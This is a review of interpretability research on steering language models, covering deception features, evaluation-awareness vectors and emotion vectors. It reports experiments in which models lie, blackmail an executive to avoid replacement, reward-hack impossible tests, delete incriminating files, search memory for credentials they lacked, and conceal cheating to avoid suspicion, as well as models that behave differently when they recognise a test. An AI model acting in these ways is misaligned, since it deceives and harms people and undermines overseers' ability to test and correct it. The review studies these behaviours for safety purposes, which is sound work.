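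The features' labels may be wrong too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) re-examines Anthropic's claims about SAE features using Llama 3.1 8B, and its title illustrates how a label can mislead. When DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at lies told by Gemma 2, most of the features labelled as deception were inactive, and only one, about secrecy, was reliably active.

It is also debatable whether the model was deceiving anyone. The prompt told it to play "ruthlessly to win", and players of such games expect each other to lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this wording rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. Their result is still a reason not to assume that turning down a feature labelled "deception" will make a model honest.

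### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two ways of getting Llama 3.1 70B to deceive. Some prompts told it to invent a false answer (fabrication) or leave out important facts (omission). Others only gave it an incentive to do so, and Luikham calls deception in response to these prompts "spontaneous". Luikham had a separate direction for each combination of prompt type and form of deception, and so could steer the model on each type of prompt with directions from both types.

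The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception partly overlapped. When Luikham computed them from the model's replies, their cosine similarity at layer 35 was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98.0% accurate on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception was 89.3% accurate on spontaneous deception. Instructed probes were also poor at telling spontaneous fabrication from spontaneous omission. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them also works on more obvious cases.

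The table shows how much steering changed a judge's deception score, which runs from 0 to 100. Luikham added a direction for prompts with an instruction to be honest and subtracted it for prompts with an instruction to deceive.

| Prompts | Type | Instructed added | Spontaneous added | Instructed subtracted | Spontaneous subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an incentive | Fabrication | +78.6 | +39.7 | −4.9 | −2.6 |
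| With an instruction | Fabrication | +78.3 | +22.4 | −85.9 | −55.0 |
| With an incentive | Omission | +25.8 | +38.1 | −32.3 | −35.7 |
| With an instruction | Omission | +81.0 | +79.8 | −65.9 | −40.0 |

Luikham concludes that steering transfers unevenly, because the instructed directions generally worked better on spontaneous prompts than the spontaneous directions did on instructed prompts. But for fabrication, the instructed direction was stronger on both kinds of prompt. Adding it raised the score by 78.6 points when the model had an incentive to deceive and by 78.3 when it had an instruction to be honest. Both scores started near zero, so the increases are comparable. This direction's effect hardly depended on the setting, and most of the uneven transfer comes from one direction being stronger than the other.

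The effect of the spontaneous fabrication direction did depend somewhat on the setting. It raised the score by 39.7 points on prompts with an incentive and by 22.4 points on prompts telling the model to be honest, so the honesty instruction may have partly counteracted it. The omission results are harder to compare because the scores started at 49.7 with an incentive and 1.1 with the honesty instruction. After Luikham added either omission direction, the scores were between 75 and 88 in both settings.

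The score on prompts with an incentive was only 6.2 to begin with, so subtracting a fabrication direction could not lower it much. Luikham therefore looked separately at the scenarios where the model had fabricated something. Subtracting the instructed direction made the reply honest in 96.6% of them, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so in 86.2%. Those percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the difference is slight. Subtracting random directions made the reply honest in 35% on average, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

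The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. A probe at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception, with 53% accuracy. The two settings' directions were also nearly perpendicular there, at least at layer 35, although Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32. So neither a probe's accuracy nor the angle between directions was a good guide to which directions could control the behaviour.

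"Spontaneous" here means only that nobody told the model to deceive. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and Luikham did not check how realistic they were. The model may have treated an incentive to lie as a cue to play a character who would lie. If so, the model was playing a role in both settings, and the similar results are weak evidence about a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

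### The claim about one pair of features

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) traced how features influence each other in Qwen3-4B. They used transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks using a small number of active features. Two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", each fed into six of the ten most common deception features.

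When Lim and colleagues steered the two features together in the negative direction, 100% of deceptive replies became non-deceptive, compared with an average of 45.8% for 28 other pairs. In the positive direction, 17.3% of non-deceptive replies became deceptive, compared with an average of 3.7%. Lim and colleagues say the result reveals interactions "not seen when features are examined alone".

But they do not report what either feature did alone, and neither appeared in the 28 other pairs, which came from the remaining eight common features. The comparison shows that these two features together had more effect than most pairs, but several explanations could produce the same 100% result. One feature may change every deceptive reply by itself while the other does nothing, either may be enough alone (redundancy), or neither may work without the other (gating).

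The special pair could also have had a larger effect partly because Lim and colleagues could steer it on more prompts. They added or subtracted five times a feature's existing activity, so steering did not change a feature on prompts where it was inactive. "Obscuring information" was active on 95 of the 100 prompts and "secrets/confidentiality" on 86, while some of the others were active on only 55 to 60.

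The paper gives p < 0.001 for both comparisons, using the other pairs as the reference. If that figure comes from the pair's rank, it is too small, because a given pair out of 29 would rank first by chance about 3% of the time.

This experiment is also the clearest case of obedience being labelled as deception. In a typical prompt, the system message tells the model to keep a code word hidden, and the user asks for it. Lim and colleagues count the reply as deceptive if the model does not reveal the word. A model that politely refused would be keeping a secret, as instructed, without saying anything false. Most of the features they found have labels such as "secret", "hiding" and "data privacy", which fit this task well. The same features might not be involved when a model tries to mislead someone.

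### Distance from the default assistant

So far, each study has changed the role by changing the prompt. A more direct test would measure the role inside the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that could be used for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activations while it played 275 characters, such as a reviewer or a ghost, and while it answered as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average minus the characters' average. A low position on it means the model is far from its default persona.

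Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to fully take on a character. Qwen, for example, introduced itself as a human software developer with ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical language. Emotional conversations and discussions about AI consciousness also moved the models away from their default assistant role, while coding and writing tasks kept them near it.

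The self-referential prompt in Berg and colleagues' experiment resembles the messages that moved Lu and colleagues' models away from their default persona, so it may have changed Llama's persona before any steering. Nobody has measured Llama's position on the Assistant Axis during that experiment. If the self-referential prompt moved Llama far from the default and the control prompts did not, the change of persona could partly explain why the effect of steering seemed to depend on the prompt.

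Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move along the axis, a method that they call activation capping. With $v$ as a unit vector pointing towards the assistant end, they replaced the residual stream $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's current position on the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If the limit is 10 and the model is at 4, the formula adds $6v$ and brings it back to 10. If the model is at 12, nothing changes. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, while capping acts only when the model has moved too far.

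They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a character. Without capping, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests. They also did not measure how well a capped model can still play a harmless character, which is the ability capping is most likely to damage. In one conversation, capped Qwen still accepted the part of a broker selling inside information, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

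A model's distance from the default assistant is weak evidence of which character it is playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon led to more harmful replies. In general, a model's position after one message had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful replies to the next. Lu and colleagues counted harmful replies, not lies, and did not steer any deception features. Their results show that persona affects safety, but not that it changes the effect of a deception feature.

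### How far does the role change a deception feature's meaning?

The role a model is playing matters for detection. Two of the older probes in von Klinski and colleagues' table did worse than chance when the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. A researcher who finds a direction by ordering a model to lie therefore cannot assume that it will detect lies told in character, or the other way round. Researchers should label a direction by how they produced the examples, such as "false answers under instruction", until tests in other settings justify a broader label.

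The evidence about steering is less clear. Berg and colleagues' features had a much larger visible effect after one prompt than after others, but the control prompts left the rate at zero. In Luikham's experiment, where the starting scores were similar, the instructed fabrication direction had almost the same effect in both settings. The failures of lie detectors do not imply that steering depends equally on role.

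Llama 3.3 70B would be a good model for a direct test, because researchers have already found both deception features and the Assistant Axis in it. They could ask it the same factual questions under three kinds of prompt: one that gives it an incentive to lie, one that asks it to play a liar, and one that orders it to answer falsely. They would choose questions that it answers falsely about half the time under each prompt, then suppress the same deception feature and measure the change in the log-odds of a false answer. If the change differed between prompts, they could repeat the test while holding the model's position on the Assistant Axis fixed. If the difference then disappeared, that would suggest the persona had caused it. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be something else in the prompt, such as the explicit order to answer falsely.

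## Do evaluation awareness and emotion features change whether a model misbehaves?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If an internal feature for "this is a test" suppresses harmful actions, a model could pass its safety tests and still misbehave in ordinary use. An incentive to cheat, or a feature for desperation, would then have little effect during a test and a larger effect outside it.

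Researchers usually steer test awareness alone and count harmful actions, which measures a cross-effect. To test for gating, they would also have to change whatever pushes the model towards the harmful action.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment with 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing its company's private techniques with students, and it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and took no harmful action in any of them.

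The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, one prompt said the model was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other said it was talking to a user. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was 1–5% or zero. Suppressing ten random SAE features reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no harmful actions.

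Features related to test awareness can therefore affect misbehaviour on their own, and general disturbance is unlikely to be the whole reason. But the control is incomplete, because the random features matched the length of the ten chosen SAE features and not the lengths of the four vectors from prompt pairs. It is also unclear how steering affected the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without ever discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that it may have been taking every action the scenario offered without considering the ethics, or that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

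Testing each scenario with the same files but no incentive to delete them would help show why the steered model deletes files. If it deleted harmless files just as often, the vector would be making it careless. If it deleted files only when they were incriminating, the vector's effect would depend on the incentive.

The results also varied between tests:

| Test | Mentions testing, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed |
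|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without steering, the rate of misbehaviour was zero in all three tests, so the apparent dependence on context may have another explanation. The model may have been so unlikely to commit financial crimes that steering made no visible difference. It also wrote less about being evaluated in that test, so there may have been less awareness to suppress.

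A similar problem affects the comparison with an earlier version of the model from partway through training. Without steering, that version misbehaved slightly more often than the later model, and suppressing test awareness raised its rate of harmful actions by much more. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that do not depend on test awareness. The later model's lower rates under steering support this. But the earlier version's larger increase does not show that the steering vectors had a weaker effect on the later model, because the same shift in log-odds adds more percentage points when the starting rate is 2% than when it is 0.1%. A shift of 3 would raise a rate of 0.1% to 2%, and a rate of 2% to 29%.

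Suppressing a feature can also change behaviour more than the feature's normal variation does. Anthropic ran each tempting scenario ten times on the earlier version without steering. Among the replies that did not mention testing, four of the SAE features only weakly predicted which were harmful. Test awareness, as measured by those features, therefore explained little of the ordinary variation in that model's behaviour.

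Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on later models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that suppressing test awareness in an early version made the model cooperate more with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing much more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

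Even if suppressing the vector clearly increased misuse, that would not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses the possibility that wondering about a test is part of how a model spots misuse. A request to help with a crime might raise the same suspicion in a test and in real use. Suppressing the vector would then remove a defence that also works outside tests, and tests without steering would still be a fair guide to the model's behaviour.

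### Steering test awareness in reasoning models

Test awareness seems to reduce harmful actions in Claude, but it can increase them in other models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe on passages in which a model wondered whether the user was testing it. They then found the 800 rows of the feed-forward weights that best matched the probe's direction, and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction. In QwQ-32B, this raised the share of replies with signs of test awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, or lowered it to 0.8%.

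To measure compliance, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging a university transcript with perfect grades. One version of that request named a real university, like Stanford, and the other named a hypothetical "Test University". The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | University | Less awareness | No steering | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
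| QwQ | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Hypothetical | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Hypothetical | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Hypothetical | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

The effect of evaluation awareness depends on the model. QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when steering made them more aware of a test, perhaps because they treated the request as having no consequences. Of the three models, only Qwen3 took more harmful actions when its awareness was suppressed, as Claude did.

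The effect of steering differs less between real and hypothetical universities when measured in log-odds than in percentage points. Suppressing awareness in Qwen3 raised compliance by 21.7 points for real universities and 30.5 points for hypothetical ones, an apparent interaction of 8.8 points, but in log-odds the effects are 1.05 and 1.26. When steering increased awareness, the effects for real and hypothetical universities differed by no more than 0.1 in log-odds in any model. The largest difference in the table is 0.37, for suppressing awareness in QwQ, which is about one standard error if the prompts are independent. Steering and the hypothetical label are therefore roughly additive in log-odds. Even a reliable difference would be an interaction between a direction and a prompt, and would not identify a second feature.

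Qwen3 complied with harmful requests more often whether steering raised or lowered its evaluation awareness, though the increase was only slight when awareness was raised. The edits themselves may have caused this by disturbing the model, especially since those that suppressed awareness could be up to five times as large. Testing random edits of the same size would help rule this out. The compliance measure is also generous, because it counts any reply that fills in the tool call, even if the resulting document is useless. On two other sets of harmful requests, where a language model judged whether the task had been carried out, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance after steering.

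### Recognising a test and choosing what to do

A model that believes it is being tested might answer in full if it thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, or refuse if it thinks the user is testing its boundaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated these two interpretations in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it mentioned a test of capability than when it mentioned a test of safety. The gap was present under every steering condition.

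That comparison shows only a correlation, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both a remark about boundaries and a refusal. But the researchers also inserted remarks about testing into reasoning that had not contained any, and 10 of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction. This is evidence that the inserted text itself affects compliance, though it could do so by reminding the model of its rules as well as by changing its belief about the situation.

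The distinction could explain part of Abdelnabi and Salem's results, since they also used Qwen3-32B and trained their probe on both kinds of remark. Compliance would rise if suppression mainly removed thoughts about safety tests. If steering the other way added both kinds of thought, their effects could largely cancel. A single vector that mixes two concepts would be enough to produce this pattern, without two interacting features. Measuring only total test awareness would not reveal the mixture.

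A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could detect test awareness in every model it examined. The best score for each model was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. In the Olmo family of open models, the signal was present before the models were trained to act as assistants. It grew during the first stage of that training and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering kept growing at every stage. A probe can therefore detect test awareness equally well in two versions of a model but have different effects when researchers steer with it.

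Mythos Preview showed signs of test awareness in 7.6% of its turns in simulated safety audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic. In most of the audit turns with these signs, the model did not mention the test. Anthropic detected these unspoken cases mainly with an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, at least in a model trained to react to tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* trained such a model and split the usual test-versus-deployment direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Steering the recognition part made the model act more as it would in a test, without a matching increase in remarks about testing. The paper also combined steering with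 ablation and concluded that saying "this is a test" reinforces the change in behaviour.

This comes closer than the Claude experiments to testing an interaction, because it changes two things at once. If recognition changes behaviour partly by causing the model to mention a test, ablating the mention would weaken the effect of recognition. The formula would then count the two as interacting, even though they form a simple chain, like the early and late components that produce self-repair. All four conditions would be needed to measure how much of the effect passes through the mention.

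Recognising a test may have little effect on behaviour in models that weren't trained to act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

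Vectors that suppress evaluation awareness in one model may not do so in another. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of the strategies from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios transferred, and steering with it changed harmful behaviour along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harmful behaviour at every strength. If awareness alone controlled harmful behaviour, we would expect raising and lowering it to have opposite effects, so this result is evidence that other factors are also involved in Kimi.

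### How researchers make emotion vectors

Test awareness concerns what situation the model thinks it is in. Emotion vectors are another kind of general feature that could change how it responds to the same temptation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made 171 of these vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the ones that changed its sycophancy.

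They first asked the model to write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. Each emotion had 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the first version of its vector is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

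Subtracting the average over all emotions removes whatever the stories have in common. To remove other unrelated content, the researchers found the main directions $u_k$ along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, taking enough of them to cover half of that variation. They then subtracted each vector's component along those directions:

$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_k (u_k^\top v_e)\,u_k$$

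The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even though only a number in the prompt changes. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read half of them. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Without steering, ratings ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important.

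The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under an emotion. The findings do not require the model to feel anything. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current passage, including the emotions of other people and fictional characters, rather than one lasting mood.

### Desperation, calm and the decision to cheat

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports two tests of misbehaviour. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector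 lowered it.

The second test gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. A model can still pass such tasks by reward hacking, or satisfying the tests without doing the real task. In one example, the model had to sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. It detected a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. Adding the "desperate" feature made reward hacking more common, and adding the "calm" feature made it less common.

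The effect of a single emotion feature on another behaviour depends on the strength or direction of steering. Moderate amounts of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but at high strength the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so a negative emotion can either encourage or restrain the same behaviour.

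Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much as subtracting the "calm" vector, but the model's writing differed. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters, while adding "desperate" led in some cases to composed and methodical reasoning. The two vectors may therefore not be simple opposites, even though the calm vector lowers the logit for the word "desperate". Applying both changes together would show whether their effects add or whether either one is enough to make the model cheat.

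Replications in open models are weaker. *Gemotions* followed the same method in Gemma4-31B, where the blackmail rate was already 86% without steering. The rate was 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. With 100 trials per condition, the gap between the two calm conditions is slightly less than two standard errors, which is suggestive at best. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* studied Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs, and found that steering along a desperate-versus-calm direction could raise or lower that rate. The same kind of steering worked poorly with the direction that predicted which runs would end in blackmail, another case where a direction was better for detecting a behaviour than for controlling it.

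The effect of desperation on misbehaviour may depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, and it often recognises tests. The published experiments steered emotions and test awareness separately, so we cannot tell whether steering with "desperate" would have more effect if test awareness were suppressed. A two-by-two experiment that varied both could show this, preferably on the early version, because its blackmail rate without steering is 22% and could rise or fall.

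### When calm makes things worse

Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview found nearly the reverse pattern for a different kind of misbehaviour, namely destructive actions the user had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers took real coding sessions containing such an action, cut each one off just before it, and let an early version of the model continue with different vectors added or subtracted.

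| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The researchers compared adding each vector with subtracting it. This cancels any disturbance that both directions cause equally, but it doesn't show which direction caused most of the effect. The same pattern appeared in unsteered sessions, where positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar points where the model stopped to think.

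The "calm" vector reduced blackmail and reward hacking in Sonnet 4.5, while the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors increased destructive behaviour in Mythos Preview. This suggests that an emotion vector's effect depends on context, but the models, tasks and vectors all differ between the two results, and the comparison does not show an interaction between two features.

Deliberation may explain the reversal. In the coding sessions, stopping to think generally made the model notice the risk. In the blackmail scenario, the model reasoned that it had only minutes left and decided to threaten the executive. If negative emotions make a model think more in both cases, the extra thought could prevent impulsive actions in the coding sessions but help the model plan a harmful one in the blackmail scenario. Researchers could test this by steering emotions while holding the amount of deliberation fixed.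 If positive emotions increase destructive actions only by reducing deliberation, that increase should disappear.

A single feature can also promote or inhibit a behaviour, depending on its strength. In one coding session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials it did not have. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, and the model went back to ordinary methods. Moderately amplifying the same feature also reduced the search, but the model called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature makes the risky action more salient at low strength and activates a sense of wrongdoing at high strength. Researchers who only suppressed the feature would conclude that it promotes the behaviour, while those who only amplified it could conclude the opposite. This reversal can occur without any second feature changing.

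### Do the vectors represent emotions or situations?

The mixed results led Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, to question the emotion labels and propose that the vectors track the kind of situation a model is in, such as having few options left or acting with a clear plan. People describe these situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would pick them up. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work because it partly pushes the model towards its representation of having no way out.

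Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both made Mythos Preview more careful. Both may do this by moving the model towards a situation that calls for caution. The situational reading also fits an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed and fell when it settled for a trivial case. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. According to Peiris, the vectors tracked the model's progress towards a finished answer, whether or not it had achieved anything.

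That episode is weak evidence against emotions, since people also feel relieved about wrong answers they believe are right. The composed cheating under "desperate" is also weak evidence. Peiris expects a real driver of desperation to produce visibly desperate text, but a person can write calmly while acting out of desperation. Peiris also objects that the emotional reading is hard to falsify if it can assign a different emotion to each kind of misbehaviour. The situational reading has the same weakness, because it can assign a different situation to each.

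The best support for the view that the vectors stand in for situations is the reversal between tasks, because we would then expect their effects to change when the match between emotion and situation changes. The best support for the emotional reading is that steering with the vectors changes preferences and misbehaviour in many settings, but a vector that overlaps with the true cause would do this too. The Tylenol result fits both readings, since a larger dose makes the situation more dangerous as well as more frightening.

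Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes Anthropic has already recorded. In one, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. SAE features for manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, but Anthropic did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the SAE features were active, they would not be measuring the representations involved in concealment. If they rose and fell with the SAE features, that would support the emotional reading. Peiris also suggests running the SAE on the failed proof and similar episodes to see whether features for reward hacking become active before or after the "desperate" vector.

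If emotion vector activations stayed flat during this kind of concealment, a monitor that looks only for desperation would miss it. That result would not show what causes reward hacking, because different misbehaviours could have different causes. The order in which features become active would not show the cause either, because the earlier feature may just be easier to detect, and something else could drive both.

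Steering would be more informative if the vectors separated emotion from situation. In the stories behind the current vectors, desperate characters presumably tend to be in desperate situations, even when the topic varies. Researchers could also write stories about calm characters who have no options left and desperate characters who still have several, then derive one vector for the emotion and another for the situation. Steering with each vector alone and with both together on the impossible programming tasks would show which one increases cheating, and whether the situation vector has a larger effect when the "desperate" vector is also active.

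## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

The studies of test awareness and emotions found side effects in the few behaviours they measured. Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and scored every reply for 67 behaviours, including empathy, brevity, strictness in refusing and writing tests for code. The list omits sycophancy and deception, so the results apply to those only by analogy.

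### From steered replies to a matrix of cross-effects

Ong and colleagues built each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. They steered the models on 96 prompts from six settings: vague requests, coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they sampled four replies at each of five steering strengths. They chose the widest range of strengths that kept the text coherent. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated each reply for every behaviour, usually on a scale from 1 to 4.

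Each cell of their matrix describes how steering behaviour $i$ changes behaviour $j$. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the steering strength increased. The cell is the average slope over all the prompts:

$$M_{ij} = \text{mean}_p\,(b_{ijp}), \qquad b_{ijp} = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)\, s_k}{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

Here $b_{ijp}$ is the slope for one prompt, $\alpha_k$ and $s_k$ are the steering strength and the score for reply $k$, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength.

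Suppose the steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The best-fit line has a slope of 0.17 per unit of strength, so it rises by 0.68 over the whole range. Ong and colleagues report this total change because some vectors tolerate a wider range of strengths than others.

If a behaviour becomes more common whether a researcher adds or subtracts the vector, the slope may be zero even though steering has an effect. Ong and colleagues found more curvature than chance would produce, but allowing for it improved the fit only slightly.

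To separate cross-effects from noise, they divided each average slope by its standard error:

$$t_{ij} = \sqrt{P}\;\frac{M_{ij}}{\text{SD}_p\,(b_{ijp})}$$

The denominator measures how much the slopes vary between prompts, and $P$ is the number of prompts. Each model has more than 3,000 cells, so an ordinary 5% threshold would flag over 150 of them even if steering had no side effects. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the flagged cells, and treated the remaining cells as zero. They also excluded vectors that failed to change the behaviour they targeted, leaving 52, 52 and 47 vectors in the three models.

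The matrix is fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small control test, steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. The ratings are less certain. A second model mostly agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, agreement met the team's standard for only four.

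### Side effects are common and share a pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a cross-effect, depending on the model, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. These are some of the largest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered towards | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
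| Resolving the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Writing punchy copy | −0.89 |

Most of these changes make replies more or less elaborate. In all three models, a single pattern of this kind accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from short answers to replies in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up explanations in steps.

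The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, and the largest shared pattern in unsteered replies explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so it is not just an effect of the rating model scoring long replies higher. But the 64% figure gives more weight to large cross-effects. About half of the individual cross-effects are mostly unrelated to the pattern, and at least 80% keep the same sign when it is removed. Researchers who find that a vector changes an unexpected behaviour should check whether it simply makes the model say more, though this will not explain every case.

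### Why the angle between vectors is a poor guide

Steering one behaviour can increase a second even though steering the second decreases the first, as with thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty in the earlier example from Gemma-3-4B. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, gives the same value in both directions, so it must get one of the two signs wrong in each of these pairs.

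Cross-effects can have opposite signs even in a linear model, so opposite signs do not show that two features interact. Let the steering vectors be $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$, and let the scores for the two behaviours depend on the activation through $w_A = (1, -1)$ and $w_B = (1, 1)$. Each vector raises the score for its own behaviour by 1. Steering with A also changes the score for B by $w_B^\top v_A = 1$, while steering with B changes the score for A by $w_A^\top v_B = -1$. The steering vectors are perpendicular, and their effects add exactly.

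Symmetry alone does not explain why similarity predicts cross-effects so badly. A symmetric measure can still get one of the two signs right in each opposite pair, so it could predict 87% to 91% of the signs among these pairs. But cosine similarity explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in cross-effects in the three models. The earlier figure of 23% comes from the best of several variants in Gemma-3-12B. The best variant differed between models, and Ong and colleagues could identify it only after measuring the matrix.

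The similarity between two behaviours' vectors sometimes correctly predicts whether steering towards one will increase or decrease the other. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.60 between its nervousness and carelessness vectors. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, but this side effect was 18% as large as the main effect. The experiment tested one pair in one direction, so it could not have revealed an asymmetry.

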